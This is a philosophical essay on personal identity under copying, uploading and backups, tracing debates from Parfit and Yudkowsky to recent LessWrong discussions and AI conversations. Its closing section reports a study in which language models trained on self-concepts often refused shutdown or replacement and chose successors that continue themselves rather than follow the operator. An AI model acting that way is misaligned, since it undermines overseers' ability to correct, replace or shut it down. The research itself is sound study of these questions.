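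Another commenter, TheOtherDave, asked what anyone would observe differently if Mark were right. Either way, a person with Mark's memories walks out of the machine and says he is fine. Mark admitted that perhaps no experiment could settle the matter, but he thought it important for ethics to know whether a machine had killed someone. This is fair, but it means that he can't support his view with the testimony of people who have been through the process.

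In a related exchange, someone held that cryonics might preserve continuity but uploading couldn't. They argued that chemistry never stops entirely in a frozen brain, so the chance of surviving was above zero. That chance seems slim, because almost nothing happens in a brain at −196 °C, and a few slow reactions wouldn't amount to the activity of its neurons. If survival requires an uninterrupted computation, cryonics very probably fails as well, and so might the heart operations. The dispute about uploads returned to LessWrong in 2024.

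### Winning the lottery by making copies

Yudkowsky was less sure of himself about what someone should expect before being copied. In 2009 he began *The Anthropic Trilemma* by saying that this was a problem he didn't know how to solve. ("Anthropic" here refers to reasoning that takes into account which observers exist, and has nothing to do with the AI company.)

Suppose the person about to split is a computer program, and one copy will see red and the other green. It seems natural to expect each colour with equal probability. If there were three copies and two of them saw red, the probability of red would presumably be two thirds. Yudkowsky then uses this way of counting to rig a lottery.

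1. The person buys a ticket with a one-in-a-billion chance, and the program stops just before the draw.
2. If the ticket loses, the program simply restarts.
3. If it wins, the computer makes a trillion copies and runs them for ten seconds, long enough to see the words "You won!"
4. The computer then merges the copies back into one program, which carries on.

If each copy counts equally, the weight of winning during the ten seconds is 10⁻⁹ × 10¹² = 1,000, and the weight of losing is about 1. The person should therefore be about 99.9 per cent sure of seeing the winning message. After the copies merge, there is only one winner or one loser again, and the odds return to a billion to one against winning.

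Yudkowsky describes five responses, which he calls horns:

1. Accept that the trick works. People could then steer their own futures by briefly buying computing power, although nobody else would notice anything unusual.
2. Expect to have won after five seconds and to have lost after fifteen. Nick Bostrom suggested this when Yudkowsky put the problem to him.
3. Deny that anyone has a personal future. It would then make no sense to expect to wake up tomorrow as oneself and not as Britney Spears.
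4. Deny that extra copies add any weight.
5. Look to quantum mechanics, where splitting doesn't cause this problem.

Bostrom's answer conflicts with a basic rule of probability. Anyone who has won after five seconds will still have won after fifteen, and anyone who has lost will still have lost. So the chance of having won after fifteen seconds should be

(1 × 0.999) + (0 × 0.001) = 0.999,

but Bostrom's answer makes it about one in a billion.

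Refusing to count copies causes other problems. In a large enough universe, every possible brain state occurs somewhere, including in Boltzmann brains, which form by chance from random matter and have false memories. If the number of copies doesn't matter, a single Boltzmann brain counts as much as all the ordinary brains in the same state, and nobody has good reason to expect the next moment to be orderly. One could also avoid the refusal by giving the winning copies a trillion different experiences, showing each a slightly different scene and making it forget the difference before the merger.

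In quantum mechanics, the total weight stays the same when a branch splits. If the winning branch has a weight of 10⁻⁹ and splits into a trillion equal parts, each part gets 10⁻²¹ and the total is still 10⁻⁹. This rule would defeat the trick, but Yudkowsky couldn't see how to apply it to computers, where anyone can add or remove processors.

Denying that there is a personal future is the option closest to Parfit's view, though Yudkowsky makes it sound more extreme than it needs to be. He takes it to imply that a selfish person could jump off a cliff without fear, because somebody else would hit the ground. For Parfit, Relation R still gives people a reason to care about tomorrow. The person who hits the ground has the jumper's memories and intentions, which an unrelated person such as Britney Spears does not have.

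Yudkowsky's reply to commenters shows why this didn't satisfy him. He imagined resolving to care only about the versions of himself who win the lottery, and to count only them as Eliezer Yudkowsky. The next day he would still look at the losing numbers and wonder what had gone wrong. What people see next doesn't seem to depend on what they care about, and he wanted to know what rule determines it. Others, including Kaj Sotala in *An attempt to dissolve subjective expectation and personal identity* (2013), tried to explain the question away.

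### Wei Dai's reply and the torture button

Wei Dai, who had raised the copying question on the Extropians list in 1997, replied that people evolved the habit of anticipation because it worked. Until now everyone has had one future self at a time, so expecting that self's experiences has been a good guide to action. He thought the habit would become harmful once people could copy and merge minds.

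Dai's alternative was updateless decision theory. An agent using it chooses the plan that works out best across all the situations it might face, and doesn't revise the plan when it finds out which situation it is in. The agent never has to ask which copy it will become. Yudkowsky objected that people can use the theory to decide what to do but not to predict what they will see next, and that he cares about what he sees next.

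Dai conceded much of this. He agreed that human preferences are largely about future experiences, and that it isn't clear how to translate them into his theory. For example, he asked whether someone who is going to be tortured in an hour should quickly make as many copies as possible, none of whom will be tortured, so as to have less reason to expect the pain. Dai thought that people would need an answer before they could switch to his theory. He suggested that, in the meantime, someone who didn't want to give up the feeling of a single life could make a copy that reasons in the new way and live under its protection.

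In 2010, as *Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I* (2011) recounts, a user called rwallace argued that anticipation isn't a fundamental feature of the world and needn't give sensible answers outside everyday life. His example was someone who orders 99 copies of himself and hopes to turn out to be the original, who keeps the property. If the machine makes all the copies at once, the chance seems to be 1 per cent. If it makes them one at a time from the original, the chance seems to halve at every step, to 0.5⁹⁹, or less than one in 10²⁹, even though the same hundred people exist at the end. The halving rule is open to question, but anyone who rejects it has to explain why it seemed right for the first copy.

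Dai replied with another case. Someone is about to become two copies, whom the experimenters will label A and B at random. A will get a button. If A pushes it, A is tortured, and if A doesn't, B is tortured for longer.

Suppose A is tortured for one hour if A pushes the button, and B is tortured for two hours otherwise. Before the copying, the person wants A to push, because that means less pain and the person is equally likely to become either copy. After the copying, A expects to feel pain only if A pushes, and so would probably not push. Dai thought that a rational A would push, because otherwise A would go against the person's earlier choice. To push consistently, A has to care about B's pain as much as A's own, so which pain A expects to feel no longer affects the decision.

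This is a good argument against letting anticipation decide what to do. But if A pushes the button, A will be the one in pain and will be right to expect it. Two strangers who agreed to draw lots would be in much the same position, and nobody would say the loser's fear was a factual mistake. One commenter thought that copying a person amounts to changing their values, since each copy still cares about "my future" but those words now refer to someone different.

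*Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I* finds a similar conflict in the lottery, by asking what trades someone would make in chocolate bars. Before the draw, the ticket holder wouldn't give up one bar so that the winning copies could have two each. After the draw, but before seeing the result, the same person would accept such a trade, because nearly everyone in that position is a winner if worlds with more observers like oneself are proportionally more likely. The earlier self would therefore pay to stop the later selves from trading, and a dealer could profit from the disagreement. The author concluded that the intuitions behind these choices were wrong. A commenter disagreed and compared the case to temporary amnesia, where people choose badly because they have lost information, not because their values are inconsistent.

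Stuart Armstrong developed a more formal approach, anthropic decision theory, which starts from decisions instead of probabilities. He applied it to problems such as Sleeping Beauty, in which a coin toss determines whether experimenters wake a woman once or twice, and she remembers no earlier waking. Armstrong claims only that following the theory brings certain gains, not that it is ideal. A could use it to decide whether to push the button, if someone first specified how much A cares about B. Twelve years after the original discussion of the trilemma, Dai told a reader who asked about it that he knew of no significant progress and had mostly given up working on it.

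## 2021 to 2026: digital people, uploads and AI systems

Wei Dai had mostly given up on the question of what a person should expect before being copied, but other writers returned to the older question of whether a person can survive as a copy. One was Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had been writing about digital people, imagined future people whose minds run on computers. Anyone with access to the computer could copy such a person like a file, so Parfit's cases would become everyday events. Karnofsky's *What counts as death?* (2021) explains how he thinks about these cases.

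### Replaced every moment

Karnofsky thinks that he stops existing at every moment and a new person takes his place. He feels like one continuing person only because each new Holden remembers the earlier ones. He cares about the later Holdens in much the way he cares about friends, because they share his personality and will carry on his relationships and projects. In his view, death in the ordinary sense is bad because it ends all that.

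If this is right, a teleporter that vaporises him and builds a copy elsewhere does only what happens anyway. He also wouldn't mind if all his cells died and regrew every second. If someone made several copies of him, he would be all of them in the sense that he would care about them all, but none of them in the sense that he isn't his own future selves either. If surgeons joined each half of his brain to half of somebody else's, he would care about the two resulting people more than about strangers but less than about himself an hour from now.

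Karnofsky calls this the same basic idea as Parfit's and cites pages in *Reasons and Persons*. He doesn't use Yudkowsky's argument from physics. But he goes further than Parfit, who thinks people continue to exist from day to day, though this involves only physical and mental connections. On Parfit's account, "he continues" and "a very similar person replaces him" look like two descriptions of the same events. Karnofsky argues for the second description on the grounds that his self of ten years ago feels like a different person, so his self a minute from now should be different too, only much less. This argument seems to support "almost entirely the same person" at least as well.

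Yudkowsky would agree with Karnofsky about the teleporter, but for nearly the opposite reason. Yudkowsky's reductionist says "I will live" because the machine takes away nothing required for survival. Karnofsky thinks that nobody survives in the strict sense, so the machine has nothing to take away. Karnofsky's view handles division better, because he never has to say that he is both Lefty and Righty. It is harder to accept in ordinary life, and he suggests that doubters try believing it for a week, expecting that they would soon feel and act normally. That may show that people can live with the view, but it isn't much evidence that the view is true.

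### Expecting to wake up elsewhere

In 2024 Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued on LessWrong that people should expect to have the experiences of their teleported copies and uploads, just as they expect to have their own experiences tomorrow.

Bensinger imagines a teleporter that sends people from a room on Earth to an identical room on a space station. Until the traveller opens the door, their brain states are the same whether or not the machine worked. Bensinger thinks the feeling of persisting through time consists of each brain state containing memories of the one before, so it would be the same in both cases. Anything that ended the traveller's experiences in only one case would have to lie outside the brain. He compares this to the claim that a purple hat appearing on Pluto would kill someone and replace them with an exact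 copy without anyone noticing.

Of the recent works, Bensinger's post follows "Timeless Identity" most directly. It leaves out the argument about identical particles, but its reasoning is much like Yudkowsky's in Soul Swap World. Ruben Bloom, who helps to run LessWrong, recommended the post partly because it took the site back to its roots. He also noted that Bensinger assumes without argument that experience depends only on the local state of the brain.

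Bensinger is more radical about causes than Yudkowsky, who still held that one brain state has to produce the next. Bensinger thinks that causes matter only because they affect which brain states occur, so a special causal link can't make one of two identical brains the real successor. His view is close to the widest of Parfit's psychological criteria, which allows any cause.

One commenter objected that both sides already agree that somebody enters the machine and somebody exactly similar comes out and looks around. In the commenter's view, they disagree only about what "I will see the space station" means, which is a matter for conceptual analysis. Bensinger replied that people who fear the machine expect oblivion, and that this is a mistaken prediction, not an unusual choice of words. He asked a friend with no philosophical training, whose answers seemed to confirm this.

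Bensinger is probably right about what many people fear. But he also challenges anyone who finds copying mysterious to name the physical fact they are missing. If there is no such fact, then "the traveller arrives" and "the traveller dies and a copy arrives" describe the same outcome, and Parfit was right to call the question empty. Bensinger can still say that whatever reason people have to expect to reach the other side of a doorway, they have the same reason to expect to arrive at the space station. That works well against anyone whose reason is a soul, but it doesn't address Eric Olson's reason, which is that the same organism walks through the doorway.

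Bensinger says that if there are two copies, the person should anticipate both experiences. He means that there will be two people, each with an equal claim to be the next stage of the original, and that each will have one of the experiences rather than both.

This leaves open how strongly to expect each successor. Another commenter imagined a quantum coin with about a one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ chance of landing heads. On the many-worlds interpretation, there will be a branch in which it lands heads, but nobody should expect heads as much as tails. So Bensinger needs a way to weight the successors. He suggested in the comments that, in a large enough universe, far more of his immediate futures are in his bedroom than in Beijing. That sounds like counting successors, which is how the person in Yudkowsky's *The Anthropic Trilemma* rigged the lottery.

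### Eleven people

The problem came up again in a later LessWrong discussion. One commenter said that after being copied once, they would expect an equal chance of being the original or the copy. Another asked what the first commenter would expect if the machine copied someone once and then immediately made nine more copies of that copy, leaving the original and ten copies.

One way to answer is to count them, which gives each person

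1/11 ≈ 9.09 per cent.

The other is to follow the steps. The first copying gives the original 50 per cent and the copy 50 per cent. The second divides the copy's share among ten people, so each of them gets

50/10 = 5 per cent.

The commenter said the chances would be equal only if the second copying came so quickly that all the copies had the same memories of the process. If that means dividing the chances at each copying when there is a delay, a pause long enough for the first copy to hear a clock tick would raise the original's chance from about 9 per cent to 50 per cent. It's hard to see why one tick should matter so much when eleven people walk out either way.

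Repeating the experiment wouldn't show which answer is right. If all eleven people went through the machine again and again, most of the resulting people would have histories that fitted the first answer. But "most" gives every person equal weight, which contradicts the second answer. This is much the same difficulty that rwallace raised in 2010 with 99 copies, and nobody in the discussion resolved it.

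### Is a person a computation?

Other critics thought that Bensinger had answered the wrong opponents. The LessWrong user sunwillrise agreed that there are no souls but argued that Bensinger was also relying on a much more specific claim, computationalism about identity, the view that being a particular person means running a particular computation. LessWrong writers had argued against souls many times, but sunwillrise, who had read nearly everything on the site about the subject, couldn't find a good argument for computationalism about identity.

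The user TAG separated two forms of computationalism. One holds that the right sort of computation is enough for consciousness, and the other that running a particular computation is enough to be a particular conscious individual. Neither follows from physicalism, the view that everything is physical, because a physicalist can think that consciousness depends on what the brain is made of, or doubt that there are any facts about identity.

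A third user, andeslodes, said that Bensinger was certain because he pictured the brain as a classical electronic circuit. Yudkowsky had similarly complained in 2008 that his opponents still thought of atoms as little billiard balls.

The critics were right that this step was missing, but it matters much more for uploads than for teleporters. A replica on Mars made of the same kinds of atoms in the same arrangement has every local physical property of the original, so a physicalist doesn't need computationalism to think it has the same experiences. An upload shares only some of the brain's organisation. Similarly, sunwillrise thought that LessWrong's usual conclusions about cryonics depended on computationalism, but that's true only if the patient comes back as an upload, not if doctors repair and restart the original brain.

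The user sunwillrise also argued that a computation is part of a simplified model of the brain, so identifying a person with a computation mistakes a map for the territory. One commenter replied by imagining a computer the size of the Moon that simulates someone's brain and body particle by particle, including any quantum effects that matter. Because this simulation leaves nothing out, anyone who still doubts that it would be the same person must object to something other than lost detail. If the objection is lost detail, the question is how much detail a person needs, since people already lose neurons every day without dying.

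The most developed defence of computationalism in the discussion began with what people say about themselves. When someone truthfully reports seeing their watch, the watch is among the causes of the report. If someone reports on their own consciousness or sense of self, that consciousness or sense of self must also be among the causes. If the person's brain had been a tenth of a degree colder, countless atoms would have been in different places, but the person would have given the same report for the same reason. So the explanation for the report lies in the brain's inputs and outputs and the algorithms that connect them, and "consciousness" and "self" most plausibly refer to some feature of those algorithms.

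A critic answered that nobody has identified any brain algorithms, and that the brain might be special-purpose hardware with no separate program to copy. Even without this objection, the defence seems to explain only why people believe they persist. A faithful upload would give the same reports about its past whether or not it was the same person, so those reports can't show that running the same algorithm is enough to be that person.

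Computationalists also have to say which computation counts. Another reader, who traced the worry to Wei Dai, imagined an upload on a computer that speeds up its own programs. The computer keeps replacing groups of simulated neurons with smaller groups that have the same inputs and outputs. The upload's behaviour never changes, but after enough replacements the result might be something like a chatbot that claims to be conscious but isn't. So some of the internal steps presumably matter, and watching the upload wouldn't reveal which ones.

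One commenter accepted computationalism about consciousness but denied that personal identity exists. On this view an upload could be conscious, and there would be no further question about whether it was the original person. Another replied that uploading would then preserve identity trivially, since there is nothing to lose. But burning the brain without scanning it would preserve identity just as well. Anyone who takes this view still needs a reason to prefer uploading to burning, and Relation R is an obvious candidate.

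### Backups

In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel asks what would happen to ordinary morality if conscious AI people could be restored from backups. He imagines one, Shriya, who stores a backup every year and dies in a parachuting accident. A week later a new Shriya arrives, restored from a five-month-old backup. She feels as if she fell asleep in March and woke up in August, and she has to retake her knitting course.

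Losing five months seems more like amnesia than death. But if the last backup had been made at age five, the restored person would probably grow into someone quite different, and the accident would seem much more like an ordinary death. Schwitzgebel suggests that death might become a matter of degree. This agrees with Karnofsky, although Schwitzgebel cites neither Karnofsky nor Parfit here.

The case also looks different to Shriya during the parachute jump. Nothing she has learned or decided since the March backup will reach the restored Shriya, so she is in the position of Parfit's dying traveller on the branch line. Parfit thought the traveller had little to fear if the overlap was short. But five months is much longer than the half-hour of memory Parfit lost to a sleeping pill, and the backup might not console Shriya much if, for example, she had fallen in love in July.

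Schwitzgebel also asks whether the restored Shriya should go to prison for a crime the original committed in July. She could argue that if the backup had been installed in a second body straight away in March, that Shriya would have lived her own life and would clearly be innocent of the July crime. Her actual case differs only in that the backup was installed later. This defence is strong, but it also seems to release her from any promise the original made in July, and Schwitzgebel thinks that after only five months she should perhaps keep it.

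### One conversation, many machines

Companies already run the same language model on many machines at once. In a 2025 manifesto on AI consciousness, the philosopher Jonathan Birch argued that users who feel they are talking to a single companion are under an illusion. One reply might come from a data centre in Vancouver, the next from Virginia and the next from Texas, and no companion moves between them.

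The philosopher David Chalmers took the other side in a paper on what people are talking to when they use language models. Like a conversation with a model, an online shopping cart runs on many machines, but it's a real virtual object that keeps its contents. Chalmers suggests that the processing steps of a conversation can likewise form a thread, because each step receives the conversation so far. If the character stays consistent enough throughout, the thread could count as one persisting conversation partner.

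Both sides of this dispute draw on Parfit directly. Birch's point about data centres is decisive only on something like the Physical Criterion. On a psychological criterion that allows any cause, the change of machine doesn't matter, so Birch also argues that too little of the mental life carries over. The model's internal states at one step leave open much of what they will be at the next, partly because these systems normally generate words with some randomness. He grants an exception when the randomness is switched off. He compares the user to a patient who sees a different doctor at every appointment, where even very detailed notes wouldn't make the doctors one person.

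The randomness doesn't seem to matter. Someone who lists five plans for the afternoon, picks one by lot and carries it out is still the person who made the list. The comparison with doctors is better, but doctors have different brains. The machines in Vancouver and Virginia have the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model responds, and both get the entire conversation. If each new doctor had an exact copy of the last one's brain and a lifetime of the same experiences, it would be much less obvious that the patient had a new doctor.

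So Relation R, with any cause allowed, may well hold within a conversation if language models have mental states. The shopping cart example doesn't show that they do, because a cart can persist without a mind. Parfit's puzzle about division also arises when a user asks for a second answer to the same message, which creates two threads with equal claims to continue the earlier conversation.

### Training models to say what "I" means

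In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (2026), Yijie Hao and Joyce Ho, computer scientists at Emory University, tested whether a language model's account of itself affects its choices. They trained five versions of each of five models with publicly available weights. Each version learned from 1,200 short exchanges that gave one account of what "I" refers to: the model's weights, the running instance, the whole family of related models, the model's goal, or its preferences. The exchanges explained what counts as the same self and when that self ends. Hao and Ho removed anything that expressed a wish or a value judgement.

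They then gave the models hypothetical decisions. In one, the operator proposes to shut down the current deployment and give its work to a second deployment with the same weights, memories, goal and preferences. The figures below are percentages averaged over the five models.

| Account of "I" | Calls an identical deployment "me" | Accepts replacement by it | Accepts replacement by an unrelated model | Approves a copy of itself |
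|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | under 1 | 47 | 58 | 15 |
| Weights | 70 | 74 | 18 | 53 |
| Family | 39 | 74 | 28 | 42 |
| Goal | 80 | 95 | 52 | 43 |
| Preferences | 83 | 84 | 13 | 45 |
| Running instance | 0 | 11 | 5 | 24 |

The first column mostly shows that the training worked, since the models had already learned from the exchanges about weights that the same weights are the same self wherever they run. The decisions are more informative. In a separate test, training on those exchanges made models 45 percentage points more likely to reject an update that deleted every copy of their weights. But when an identical deployment would remain, the same models accepted deletion 74 per cent of the time.

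Hao and Ho cite *Reasons and Persons* and present these scenarios as an empirical test of Parfit's claim that identity isn't what matters in survival. They cite a paper that Yudkowsky co-wrote on designing AI systems to accept correction, but not "Timeless Identity".

It isn't a very good test of Parfit's claim. Parfit thought that people could accept replacement even if the replica was somebody else, but the models that accepted it had mostly learned that the other deployment was themselves, which is closer to Yudkowsky's "two originals". The models trained on the running instance come nearest to Parfit's case, because they had learned that an identical process was a different individual, and they accepted replacement only 11 per cent of the time. They chose as if identity mattered, but this is evidence about how models extend what they learn in training, not about what anyone should care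 about in their own survival.

The numbers should also be read with some caution. One of the untrained models declined to decide about replacement in 69 per cent of its responses. Hao and Ho excluded those responses, so that model's contribution to the 47 per cent figure rests on only 20 answers. They also trained each version only once, and they measured choices in imagined situations, not actions on real systems.

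Within those limits, the four accounts that allow several selves roughly tripled approval for a copy that had no practical use. In another scenario, the models chose how to train their own successor. Untrained models chose a successor that would follow the operator in 96 per cent of cases. Models trained on family, goal or preferences did so in 41 to 46 per cent of cases, and about as often chose to make the successor a continuation of themselves.
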